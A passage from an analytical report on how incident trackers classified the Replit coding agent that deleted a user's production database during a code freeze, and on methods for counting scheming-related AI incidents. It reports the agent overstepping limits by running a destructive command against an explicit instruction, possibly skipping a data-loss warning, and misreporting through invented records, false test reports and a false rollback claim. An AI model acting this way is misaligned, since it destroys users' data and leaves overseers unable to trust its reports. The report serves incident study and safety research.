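The models performed clearly worst on the EU risk level, so the team reworked the instructions for it. It had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every scheme. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new cases. The team acknowledges this and plans to set aside other human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

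The baseline also somewhat favors the models. The team compares each model's agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose the reviewers agree on 7 incidents out of 10 and settle the other 3 by adopting one reviewer's answer each time. On average, a reviewer then matches the consensus on 8.5 out of 10, so a model that scores 7 would meet the baseline but do worse than the average reviewer. More generally, if the reviewers agree on a share *a* of the incidents, the fairer target is (1 + *a*)/2.

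For entry 1152, the pilot gives modest evidence that people reading the same articles would probably also choose the labels "AI", "post-deployment" and "unintentional". It gives much weaker evidence for 7.3. Only two of the ten incidents came from domain 7, and both may have been ordinary capability failures, because 7.3 makes up nearly all of that domain. The pilot therefore barely tested whether a model can tell 7.1 from 7.3, which is the distinction at issue for this entry. The reviewers also saw only press reports, so even perfect agreement would show that the model classifies those reports as experts do, without establishing what the agent actually did.

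The labels may change, because the team intends to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and new instructions. Anyone citing 7.3 should therefore give the date they looked it up. The team is also considering having the model score how relevant every category is instead of choosing one. This would suit the Replit case well, because lack of capability, false information and conflicting goals could each get a score.

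### The schemes that nobody applied

The AI Incident Database applied only the MIT taxonomy to entry 1152. Its *List of taxonomies* includes two others, and both cover questions that the MIT labels don't address.

The scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by harm. It separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and events that caused harm from near misses. A CSET annotator would have had to decide how to classify the deletion of a database that was later restored. According to the AI Incident Database, two people classify each incident independently and others review their work.

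The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme classifies the technical causes of incidents. Annotators mark each cause as known or potential, save the passage from the report that supports the label, and explain their reasoning. An annotator could have recorded a capability failure as a potential cause and cited the supporting sentence. The shared database might have been harder to classify, because the scheme focuses on the AI's technical failings and the scheme's creators are still discussing how to handle other causes.

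Neither omission is unique to the Replit case. As of 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the CSET scheme to 214 of them and the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme to 188, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Mylius automated the annotation because careful human annotation is slow, which is also why no human has assigned entry 1152 a cause in any of the database's schemes.

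### The OECD entry

The OECD monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, consists of a short summary, a paragraph on why the event counts as an incident, and a set of category fields. The summary and the explanation are both tagged "AI generated" and come with a notice that they should not be taken as the official views of the OECD or its members.

According to the summary, the agent ignored instructions, deleted the database and "fabricated data to cover up the error". But the first invented records predate the deletion, so the summary combines two separate complaints and adds a motive linking them. The press coverage makes this an easy mistake, since the Cybernews headline lists the wiped database, the 4,000 invented users and the lies "to cover its tracks" in a row. The summary also omits the statement about rollback, which is the best-documented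 of the agent's false statements.

The plainer error is in the paragraph of reasons, which bases the decision partly on "permanent data loss", although the rollback had restored the data. This matters because the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm to health, to critical infrastructure, to legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Only harm to property fits here. Without a permanent loss, that harm consists of a database that was unavailable for perhaps a day, plus the time and money Lemkin spent on the problem. That could still count as an incident, and calling it a hazard would be too lenient.

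The same paragraph attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse". "Misuse" would imply that Lemkin was at fault, but none of the press reports says he misused the agent. The word is probably a mistake. The OECD's definition refers to the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems, and the model may have changed "use" to "misuse" when paraphrasing it. The paragraph's last sentence mentions only malfunction. The OECD entry is therefore better counted as attributing the harm to malfunction alone.

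The category fields add little. The entry lists the harm as economic or property-related and reputational, and the affected party as business. It describes the system's task as content generation and "Interaction support/chatbots", which would fit a program that only produces text. No field indicates that the agent could run commands on a live database, and the permissions reading depends on that fact.

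#### How the monitor produces its text

The process starts with Event Registry, a service that scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out what happens next:

1. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
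2. The models repeat this for each article about the event. If most articles come out as a hazard, for example, the event becomes a hazard too.
3. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and the category fields from three articles. The monitor picks these from different outlets, according to how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
4. The monitor compares the new summary with existing ones, and o3-mini decides whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar.

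The third step probably explains the claim of permanent loss. The reports from Tom's Hardware, The Register, Cybernews and The Cyber Express don't call the loss permanent, but only The Register's mentions that the rollback worked. The other three describe a wiped database. A model given three articles of that kind would have had no evidence that the data had survived. Atherton had The Register's report attached to his entry, and his description mentions the recovery.

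The published method includes no step that would correct the mistake. The OECD states that it "does not independently verify" the information, and it describes no stage at which a person reviews the text. The monitor writes the summary and fields only once, when it adds the event. It attaches new articles for up to four days without updating the summary, and is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. The vote among articles can change an incident into a hazard, but it can't remove a false detail. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, which could bring in better evidence for new cases.

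The two trackers' agreement on malfunction supports that reading less than two independent investigations would. Language models produced both classifications from press reports, and both sets of reports ultimately rest on Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply.

### AIAAIC, and what neither entry can record

A third general tracker, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also collects public reports but uses different methods. Searches found no AIAAIC entry on the Replit episode. AIAAIC's view of the case is therefore unknown, since the search results do not show that it decided to leave the case out.

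Neither of the two existing entries has a field for the permissions the agent held or for false statements it made. These details can appear only in free text or indirectly through a broad category, so a researcher who counts incidents by label will not find the Replit case under a heading for permissions or false statements.

| What a classifier might look for | AI Incident Database, entry 1152 | OECD monitor |
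|---|---|---|
| Author | Human editor for the text; language model for the MIT labels | Language models |
| Cause | Lack of capability or robustness, with AI as the entity | "Malfunction and misuse", in free text |
| Intent | Unintentional | No field |
| Recovery of the data | Title mentions loss; description mentions delayed recovery | Wrongly gives the loss as permanent |
| Permissions | No field; "unauthorized" in the title refers to Lemkin's instruction | No field; nearest category is "Robustness & digital security" |
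| False statements | No field; rollback statement and fake data in the description; subdomain 3.1 available but not chosen | No field; fake data in the summary; rollback statement missing |

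## How trackers of agent behaviour classified it

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, built a tracker for AI systems that disobey or mislead their users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how they searched the social network X for signs of "scheming", which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It cites the Replit episode as one of the "real-world misalignment incidents" that first became public on X.

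The researchers cite the deletion briefly, without scoring it, when they explain why they chose X. Their source is Fortune's article rather than Lemkin's posts. They say the episode "forced an update to Replit's AI agent", although most of the changes Masad announced were to the platform around the agent. Their data starts on 12 October 2025, three months after the deletion, so the episode should not be in their count, but it was included because people retold the story later.

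Simon Mylius, the second author, also built the tool that labelled the same episode a lack of capability for the AI Incident Database. The two labels come from different instructions to a language model, not from opposing groups of researchers.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers worked in four steps:

1. **Collection.** They gathered posts that mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or a word of alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. "Replit", "delete", "lie" and "without permission" are all among the search terms. This produced 3,391,950 posts up to 12 March 2026.
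2. **Screening.** A fast, cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly unrelated. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, read each remaining post and its images. It gave a score from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence of scheming or related behaviour was. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and did not describe experiments.
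4. **Deduplication.** Software grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, such as "Replit" and "delete data". After a review of the larger groups, 698 incidents remained.

The 698 incidents are classed as "scheming-related", which is a much weaker claim than calling them all scheming. The term covers misalignment without concealment, concealment without misalignment, and behaviour that might be a precursor to either. Most of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score: 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

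In the only incident scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. This took several steps toward one aim, and the agent's standing instructions, which its owner later shared, did not ask for anything of the kind. Nobody has shown a comparable sequence in the Replit case.

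### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts with the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, the statistic also used in the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot. The researchers averaged the two scores into a consensus and had the reviewers discuss any post where their scores differed by more than two points. The researchers then ran nine models on the posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed best with the consensus, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent across runs.

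This result does not show that the model outperforms experts, because a consensus is easier to match than a single reviewer, as in the MIT pilot. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the reviewers' errors are independent, a third reviewer of the same quality should reach about 0.70/√0.85, or 0.76, against the average. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as that. The researchers also picked it as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which slightly inflates its score.

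A bigger problem is that the test could not measure how often the model wrongly passed harmless posts, the error that matters most for the count. Only about 0.5% of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed one harmless post in 400, it would add some 460 false reports, about half of the 895. A sample of 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low, especially when the researchers chose many of them because they contained the behaviour in question.

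So the check supports using the score to rank posts, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say is its purpose. It gives less support to any single incident that scored exactly 5.

### Why disobedience counts as misalignment here

The paper's main text defines misalignment as a difference between the AI system's *goals* and what its developers or deployers want. The researchers' prompt for the scoring model defines it more broadly, as a difference between the system's "actions or objectives" and what its user, developer or deployer intended. The prompt's examples include "deleting valuable data, disobeying explicit instructions" and manipulating tests in order to pass them.

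The deletion meets that definition, and the classifier doesn't have to determine what goal the agent had, if any. The MIT scheme's subdomain 7.1, by contrast, requires the AI to have a goal of its own. The same command can show both "misalignment" in the Centre's sense, which describes how an action relates to the user's wishes, and "lack of capability", which explains why the agent took the action.

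The prompt also gives strong grounds for not counting the deletion. "Mundane errors and hallucinations" come first in its list of common false positives. The model should score made-up statements above 0 only if there is evidence that they were strategic, and it should "default to mundane error" when in doubt. But the researchers don't say how to score an act that is both a mundane error, which one part of the prompt excludes, and a violation of an explicit instruction, which another part counts. An agent that deletes data against orders because it misjudged the state of the database fits both descriptions.

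Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the more serious harms in their data, including the database deletions, might be "better explained by capability limitations", such as misreading instructions and failing to foresee consequences. They call the line between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" inherently blurred, and they say it is hard to establish scheming in any individual incident. They do not claim to have proved that the Replit agent schemed.

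In many of the paper's cases, a coding agent kept writing or deploying code after its user had forbidden it. The paper suggests that training a model to code might give it an implicit goal of coding, which it then protects against restrictions. Lemkin's complaint that he could not make a freeze hold for more than a chat or two fits this hypothesis, but it fits equally well with an agent losing track of an instruction as a conversation grows. The paper includes no test that would separate the two explanations.

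### The rubric applied to each act

The Centre's model scores whole posts, so it does not score the deletion and the false statements separately. The table gives each an illustrative score; these scores are not the Centre's. They assume a post containing the best first-hand evidence for each act, and they follow the prompt's rule of choosing the lower score when two seem possible.

| Act | Illustrative score | Reason |
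|---|---|---|
| Invented records | 3 | Lemkin described them specifically, but an agent that fills an unfinished app with sample data may be making an ordinary error |
| False test reports | 4 | Manipulating tests is on the prompt's list, but only the agent's own admission explains how it did so |
| Deletion during the freeze | 5 | Deleting valuable data and disobeying an instruction are both on the list, and Masad confirmed the deletion; no log of the command is public |
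| Hiding the deletion | 2 | A claim by Lemkin, with no message that shows it |
| Claim that rollback was impossible | 3 | A screenshot shows the statement, but the agent's lack of internal documentation explains it at least as well as a strategy does |
| The agent's confession | 1 | An admission conceals nothing, and its wrong details look like ordinary errors |
| Further freeze violation | 3 | The agent broke an instruction again, but nobody described what it changed |

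Only the deletion reaches the threshold, and its score of 5 is open to dispute. A reader who gives weight to the agent's remark that the database looked empty could choose 4, the level for cases where innocent explanations "remain plausible". The rubric's example of a 6 is a single unexpected action, so that score could also fit if disobedience is considered enough.

Another reason some of the low scores are uncertain is that the scoring instructions conflict. Levels 2 and 3 of the rubric allow for posts without a transcript, but a separate rule in the prompt sets every such post to 0. If the model followed that rule, the alleged hiding of the deletion would score 0, and the invented records and the later violation might too.

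The rollback statement is well documented, but it surprisingly scores below the deletion in this table because the prompt requires evidence of strategy before a falsehood counts. The Centre's process may be less strict in practice. Its examples of "strategic deception" include a coding agent that falsely reported saving files to disk, with no motive given. In another example, an agent invented data to make a repair look successful and later said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". In a third, an AI system admitted to making up the results of a trading test "to sound authoritative".

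The last two are close to Lemkin's complaint about test results, and in both the evidence for the motive is the system's own later explanation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its output, and that incidents that rest mainly on it need extra caution. They don't extend the warning to confessions, though the same doubt applies. If Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the Replit agent's description of itself as "lazy and deceptive", it could easily score the test reports at 5 or 6.

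Scoring a whole post can also produce a higher score than any part of it would get alone. The rubric's level 8 mentions evidence of both misalignment and covertness. A post saying that the agent deleted a database and then lied about it offers both, even if the lying is only alleged. The model also outputs separate ratings for misalignment, covertness and harm, and a flag for mundane error, but the paper's main counts use only the overall score. Someone with access to the underlying data could use the other ratings to treat the deletion and the lying separately.

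The deletion would probably rate "low" on the harm scale in the same prompt. That level covers consequences that need only routine correction, and Lemkin got his data back with a feature Replit already offered.

### One episode counted up to four times

The published data contains no posts from July 2025. An appendix on deduplication describes five later posts about Replit, which the software merged into one incident, called Group 196, and a review then split into five.

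| Date of post | Description in the appendix | Likely event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | Production database with more than 1,200 executive records deleted during a code freeze | Lemkin's case |
| 2 December 2025 | Round-up of destructive actions by Replit, Cursor and Google Antigravity | Several cases |
| 21 December 2025 | "A later report of the production database deletion" | Lemkin's case |
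| 29 December 2025 | Codebase wiped during a test run, followed by a lie about it | Probably Lemkin's case |
| 22 January 2026 | Follow-up report of the codebase wipe | Probably Lemkin's case |

The appendix describes one of these posts as a later report and another as a follow-up, so those two are duplicates. The codebase posts may also refer to the July incident, but this is an inference. Their description closely matches The Cyber Express's headline from the time, which mistook the database for a codebase and mentioned lies. "Test run" would also fit Lemkin, who was trying out the product. However, the appendix doesn't link to the posts, and an unrelated user could have lost a codebase in December.

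If all four posts concern Lemkin's case, the study counts one episode four times, and that episode happened before the study period began. The fifth entry, the round-up, isn't a distinct incident either.

The mistake comes from how the review treated dates. The software's 60-day limit applies only when it merges two groups, so a chain of merges can cover a longer period. The five Replit posts spanned 93 days, which the review counted as a sign that the software had wrongly chained separate events together. It also treated dates weeks or months apart as evidence of different incidents. That works for posts about something that has just happened, but fails for a famous story, which people retell for months.

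The same review split a group of six posts about Claude deleting data, which spanned 67 days. That split was right because each post described different files in a different setting. But the review kept together eleven posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory, although they spanned 90 days. Details are a better guide than timing to whether posts describe the same event, and the details in the October and 21 December posts pointed to one event.

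The paper calls this step "manual review" but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it. The same model that scored the posts therefore seems to have done the sorting or assisted with it.

#### What the duplicates change

Removing all four posts would reduce the total from 698 to 694, or by 0.6%. Removing the round-up as well would leave 693. Neither removal would change any conclusion in the paper.

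The paper's best-known finding is that incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Only the October post falls in either month. Correcting the error by removing that post would lower the first month's count to 64 and raise the growth factor slightly, from 4.91 to 4.98.

The limit of four applies only to this group. The software merges posts by product and type of action, so a post that focused on the agent's lies could have ended up in another group, and the review covered only groups of three or more posts.

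The effect is much larger for anyone studying Replit deletions, who would find five incidents in this data between October and January when there may have been no new ones. The split also hides how well known the case was. The researchers chose X partly because news-based trackers miss most incidents of this kind, and they report that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of theirs. Lemkin's case, however, reached the press within days, and it probably entered the Centre's data because the press had made it famous.

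Every post in the final data scored at least 5, so Claude Opus 4.6 rated a scheming-related explanation as more plausible than a mundane one for at least two accounts of the deletion of Lemkin's database. This agrees with the illustrative score of 5 above. But the posts might also have repeated the allegation of lying, so their scores don't show that the model classified the deletion by itself as misalignment.

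### Later counts and a stronger name

The Centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (Sina, 2026) gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 identified by 9 August. Its text reads as if 1,664 were the total since monitoring began, but its headline gives that number for 2026 alone. *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (Eastern Eye, 2026) also treats the total of more than 1,600 as a figure for 2026. Neither report mentions a correction of the earlier 698. Anyone citing a count of Replit incidents would do well to look at the individual posts first.

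The project has also renamed the category and now reports "loss of control" incidents. Eastern Eye defines these as cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming or behaviour related to scheming, which is the old definition of a scheming-related incident. The new name sounds considerably more serious, but the threshold is the same. *Scheming in the wild* itself describes loss of control as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and Lemkin's case came nowhere near that. A classifier who applies the Observatory's label to his case should quote the definition next to it.

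One headline count can also become part of another. The OECD monitor has its own entry for the Replit deletion. In March 2026 it added OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), which records the Centre's study itself as one "AI incident". The monitor's models classified the study this way from news reports about it, although they rated at least one of those reports a hazard because it described no direct harm. The August figures also have an entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A tally of OECD entries therefore counts a study of 698 incidents the same as a single deleted database, and includes Lemkin's case both directly and through the study.

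## Classifying the deletion: malfunction, permissions or disobedience

None of the trackers had a record of the command that destroyed Lemkin's data, so they labelled the deletion by its result. The command is a better starting point because it limits the plausible claims about the agent's behaviour.

### What the command does

In the confession that Heise quotes, the agent named one command, "npm run db:push", which runs a script saved in the project under the name "db:push". No report reproduces the script. It most likely called the push command of Drizzle, a tool that lets programmers describe a database's structure in code. Replit later built its automatic database updates on Drizzle, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*.

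According to Drizzle's documentation, the push command first reads the project's schema file, which lists the tables and columns the database should have. It then reads the structure of the live database, works out which statements would make the database match the file, and runs them. If the database contains a table that is no longer in the file, push can generate a statement that deletes the table and all its records, without the agent having to write a delete command.

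Push can also empty a table but keep its structure, which programmers call truncating. The source code in Supermodel Tools' *pgPush()* has a list of tables to truncate next to its lists of tables and columns to remove. A typical trigger is a new required column for which existing records have no value.

Push changes nothing when the schema file and the database match. So if push destroyed Lemkin's data, the two must have differed. He and the agent had rewritten core pages on 17 July, and that work could easily have altered the schema file. In that case, the agent may have changed the file with Lemkin's approval, then applied the change to the live data without it.

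Drizzle's code also contains a safeguard. Before making a change that would lose data, the tool prints a warning in capitals that the action "CANNOT BE REVERTED" and asks the user to abort or continue. The agent may have taken its false claim about rollback from a warning like this. A "force" option skips the question. The other common command of this name, Prisma's *db push*, stops with an error unless the caller adds an option to accept the loss.

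Nobody has explained how the agent got past this step, and few other missing facts would change the classification as much. If the saved script already contained the force option, the agent saw no warning and may have had no indication that the command would delete anything. If the agent added the option or answered yes, it probably went ahead after reading that data would be lost. The copy of the code is undated, and the version in Lemkin's project may have behaved differently.

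### What an empty database would imply

The agent said it ran the command because the database appeared empty. SaaStr says, slightly more specifically, that the agent saw "empty database queries". An empty result means that the table exists but holds no matching records, since a query on a missing table normally returns an error.

If the query missed records that were still there, the push destroyed them, and the agent's first mistake was to misread a result. But the push destroyed little or nothing if something else had already emptied the database, in which case the agent confessed to the wrong command. Another command or a unit test could have emptied it. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting to "database commands", in the plural, and Lemkin later found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

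The agent could also have been looking at the wrong database. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on Replit's user forum, a customer describes losing a production database for eight hours because the agent had connected to a different one. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Lemkin's case.

A push can rebuild missing tables but can't restore the records they held, so it was a poor response to missing records. It would also have been a roundabout way to destroy data on purpose. If the agent correctly named the command it ran, the deletion looks most like a botched repair, which favours classifying it as a malfunction.

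### Whether the model had the freeze in front of it

The best evidence that the agent knew about the freeze is that it quoted the rule afterwards. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes another such reply: "I understand you're not okay with me making database changes without permission". But these replies came after the deletion, and Lemkin's question had mentioned a "code and action freeze". The agent could have learned the rule from his question, or opened replit.md only after he asked. Its replies show that it had access to the rule on 18 July, but they don't show whether the rule was in the context window when the model generated the command.

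The instruction was probably in front of the agent, since a file of standing rules is meant to be given to it each time. The later violation that The Register reports also counts against forgetting. A long conversation can bury an early instruction or push it out of the context window, but Lemkin said the agent broke the freeze again in their first exchange that day. This isn't conclusive, because the scaffolding may have carried over text from earlier sessions. Forgetting remains possible, as the forum customer complained that Replit's agent could not keep the database set-up in context over months of work, although a database set-up is harder to retain than a short ban.

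The model could also have had the rule in its context but misjudged what it covered. A push changes the database but not the code files, so a narrow reading of "code freeze" wouldn't include it. Lemkin's standing rule leaves less room for this mistake, because it banned all changes without permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first.

### What could have stopped the command

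No technical control enforced the freeze. SaaStr calls enforcement "simply impossible within Replit's architecture", and Tianzhou describes a rule in a prompt as "a request, not a lock". He adds that an ordinary sandbox, which restricts what a program can do on its own machine, would have missed the problem because the command reaches the database over a network connection, and the sandbox can detect only the connection. A lock on the code files would have failed for a similar reason. Enforcing the freeze would have required a check where the database statements run, to reject any that delete tables.

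Lemkin's remark that apps like Replit offer no way to enforce a freeze was therefore accurate about Replit in July 2025, but it doesn't show that a freeze is unenforceable in principle. Tianzhou's technical point is sound, though his company sells the kind of product he recommends.

The agent also had write access to production, which allowed it to delete the data. It needed that access for its ordinary work because development and production shared one database. Replit couldn't have made the live data read-only without also preventing the agent from building the app. The fault in the permissions was therefore the shared database rather than an overlooked setting.

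### Two counterfactual tests

If the agent had obeyed every instruction, it would have seen the empty results, stopped and told Lemkin, and the data would have survived the night. But if Lemkin had lifted the freeze the next morning and asked for a new feature, an obedient agent could have run the same command with the same result. Even during the freeze, the rule only required the agent to ask, and Lemkin, who was not a programmer, might well have agreed to a request to "push the schema".

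Another forum post, *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, suggests that this danger was real. A customer quotes the agent as saying that all his earlier data had disappeared during a migration (a planned change to a database's structure). The agent's explanation deserves the same caution as the confession to Lemkin, but it involves no broken order.

If the agent had been as disobedient as Lemkin believed but could only read the production database, the database would have rejected the push. The agent would still have broken the freeze, but Lemkin would have lost no data. This assumes that the agent couldn't find another way in. Replit now advises customers to check whether their project holds connection details for a database of their own, because the app may be using that one. It isn't clear that Replit's separation of databases would protect a customer's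 own database.

| | Agent can write to production | Agent can only read production |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys the freeze | No deletion that night; the same risk once the freeze ends | No deletion |
| Agent breaks the freeze | Deletion, as in Lemkin's case | Failed attempt; a broken instruction without any loss |

The agent's behaviour and its permissions were joint causes of the database's deletion, because it would not have happened without both.

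Safety engineers would draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harm and works back through the conditions behind it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration by Mylius, who applied the method to AI incidents and had language models infer possible causes from reports. In a fault tree for Lemkin's case, the loss requires three conditions: the agent issued a destructive command, its credentials allowed the command, and no check stopped it. Any one of several causes could explain why the agent issued the command: the freeze was missing from the context, the model misapplied it, or the model overrode it.

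The public evidence for the three conditions is good, but it offers little basis for choosing between the explanations. The permissions explanation has an advantage because the permissions are easier to establish, which has little to do with how much they contributed to the deletion.

The tests are limited because many things were necessary for the loss that nobody would code as a cause, such as Lemkin's decision to build an app. A classifier picks out the conditions that depart from what people could reasonably expect. Both causes meet that standard here, since users expect an agent to follow a direct order, and separate development and production databases were already standard practice.

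### The case for permissions

Replit's main remedies fit the permissions reading. Separate databases remove the access that made the loss possible. Plan Mode, the planning-only mode, stops the agent from making changes while the user is thinking aloud. Plan Mode is a weaker remedy for this case, partly because it gives no protection once the user switches back to building. Replit's announcement, as PulseAugur lists it, also promises only that Plan Mode will not initiate changes "to your codebase". A push changes the database, not the code, so it is unclear from that wording whether the mode would block one.

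But a remedy shows what would have prevented an event, which isn't always what caused it. Replit also had a practical reason to choose these remedies, since it controlled the platform and could start changing it over a weekend, while the models came from Anthropic. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of what it thought had gone wrong.

This objection is right that permissions can't explain why the agent ran the command during a freeze. But that doesn't make disobedience the real cause, because better instruction-following, like tighter permissions, is just something that would have prevented the loss. The comparison with a sprinkler also understates the role of the shared database. Replit had chosen a design in which routine changes to an app's structure ran directly on live records, which made an accident more likely in the first place.

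There is an established category for weaknesses like this. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, calls it "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a language model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It gives three root causes:

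- **Excessive functionality** means that the agent has tools it doesn't need. This is the weakest fit, because an agent that builds apps needs some way to change a database's structure.
- **Excessive permissions** means that the agent's tools have more rights on other systems than the task requires. Write access to live records during development work is a clear example.
- **Excessive autonomy** means that the agent can take high-impact actions without a person's approval. Lemkin had demanded approval, but the platform did not require it.

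The category suits the Replit case because a classifier can apply it without knowing why the model issued the command. For the same reason, applying it isn't evidence against disobedience. It describes a weakness in a system rather than an event, so it belongs in a field for causes or contributing factors. As a label for the whole incident, it would leave out the instruction that the agent broke.

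*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions Lemkin's case among several and argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" but tool failures. Madden writes that push commands delete any data that no longer matches the schema. When a warning blocks an agent, the error message often names the option that skips it, and the agent uses that option. Madden works for Prisma, a database toolmaker, and is promoting a version without these commands, and he doesn't show that this happened in Lemkin's case. A dangerous tool also wouldn't rule out malfunction or permissions as causes, since it makes a mistaken command more destructive and write access lets that command reach live data.

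### The case for disobedience

There is good evidence that the agent disobeyed Lemkin in the sense that it did something he had forbidden. Classifying the deletion as disobedience is interesting only if it also means that the agent acted on an aim different from Lemkin's.

Ezell and colleagues classify an agent's errors as failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. Under this scheme, the model made an observation error if it failed to register the freeze. It made an error of understanding if it interpreted the freeze as covering only code, or an empty result as a lost database. It made a decision error if it recognised the ban and ran the command anyway, and an execution error if it selected a harmless check but issued the wrong command. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume a human-like mind.

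Only the decision error could involve a different aim, though it need not. Ezell and colleagues note that an agent can badly resolve a conflict between its instructions. Developers train some models to give the platform's standing instructions priority over the user's. If Replit's instructions told the agent to keep the app working, the model may have disobeyed Lemkin's freeze in order to follow them. None of the press reports gives Replit's standing instructions, so nobody outside the company can easily check this.

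An agent that breaks a rule because it is acting on a different aim should work around obstacles, for instance by adding a force option after a warning or looking for another credential. It would keep breaking the rule even when the user repeats it just before the command, and it could state correctly, if asked beforehand, that the rule forbids the command. An agent that has lost track of the rule should follow it much more reliably just after the user repeats it. Lemkin's repeated complaints come closest to such a test, and they suggest that repetition helped only briefly. But without his exact prompts, nobody can check how clearly he repeated the rule.

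Research on other agents shows that a clear override can be visible in an agent's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. But written reasoning may not be accurate, and they also warn that penalising such plans in training can teach a model to hide them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's cases of coding agents that ignored a ban show that Lemkin's experience was not unusual, but they do not explain why it happened.

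The agent's confession does little to help classify the deletion. The agent said it "panicked", which would fit a decision error, but it wrote this after Lemkin had accused it, and it's the sort of explanation a person would give. A message written before the deletion command would be much stronger evidence.

### The records an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information for investigating an agent's action. Activity logs cover all inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, with timestamps. System documentation covers the exact model version, its settings and recent changes. Tool information covers what the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before and after.

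The most useful record for classifying the deletion is the model's full input just before the command. It would show whether the model had been given the freeze instruction and what the agent had read about the empty database. The database log would show which statements ran, and whether they removed tables or only emptied them. An investigator could replay the same input many times on the same model, with and without the freeze, to see how much difference the instruction made.

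This kind of inquiry can work. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how a software company traced a different agent's deletion using the database's internal tables and the agent's session transcript. The agent's notes from the time showed that it believed its command was read-only. A similar record would settle most of the argument about the Replit agent.

It may be too late to settle how the deletion should be classified, because much of the evidence may be gone. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Lemkin's rollback probably replaced the damaged database. The remaining evidence would be whatever Replit saved for its promised postmortem.

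### The label the evidence supports

The deletion is best classified as a destructive action against an explicit instruction, with excessive permissions as a joint cause. Why the agent violated the instruction is unknown. Confidence is high that excessive permissions contributed, because Masad confirmed that an agent doing development work deleted production data. Confidence is fairly high that the agent violated an instruction, based on Lemkin's posts and the rule in his screenshots. It is only moderate that the agent ran the push command, which only the agent reported, and low that the agent had an aim of its own.

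Some schemes require a single label, and "permissions" is the right one for a field that records what allowed the harm. If the field records how the AI system failed, the deletion fits best under malfunction, as a failure to follow an instruction, and subdomain 7.3 is a reasonable place for it. A classifier who uses the Centre's broader definition can also call the deletion misaligned, if the definition appears next to the label. In a field for intent, "unknown" is better than "unintentional" if the scheme allows it.

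| Missing fact | Where an investigator might find it | How it could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the saved script contained a force option | Lemkin's project files | If it did, malfunction becomes more likely; if the agent added the option, a deliberate override does |
| The statements that removed the data | Database log | Could confirm the push or show that something else emptied the database first |
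| Whether the freeze was in the model's context | Replit's scaffolding logs | If it was missing, the agent did not override it |
| The model's reasoning before the command | Replit's or Anthropic's logs | A stated reason for ignoring the freeze would support disobedience in the stronger sense |
| The standing instructions that Replit gave the agent | Replit | A conflict with the freeze would shift part of the behavioural cause to Replit |

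## Classifying the false statements: error, confabulation or deception

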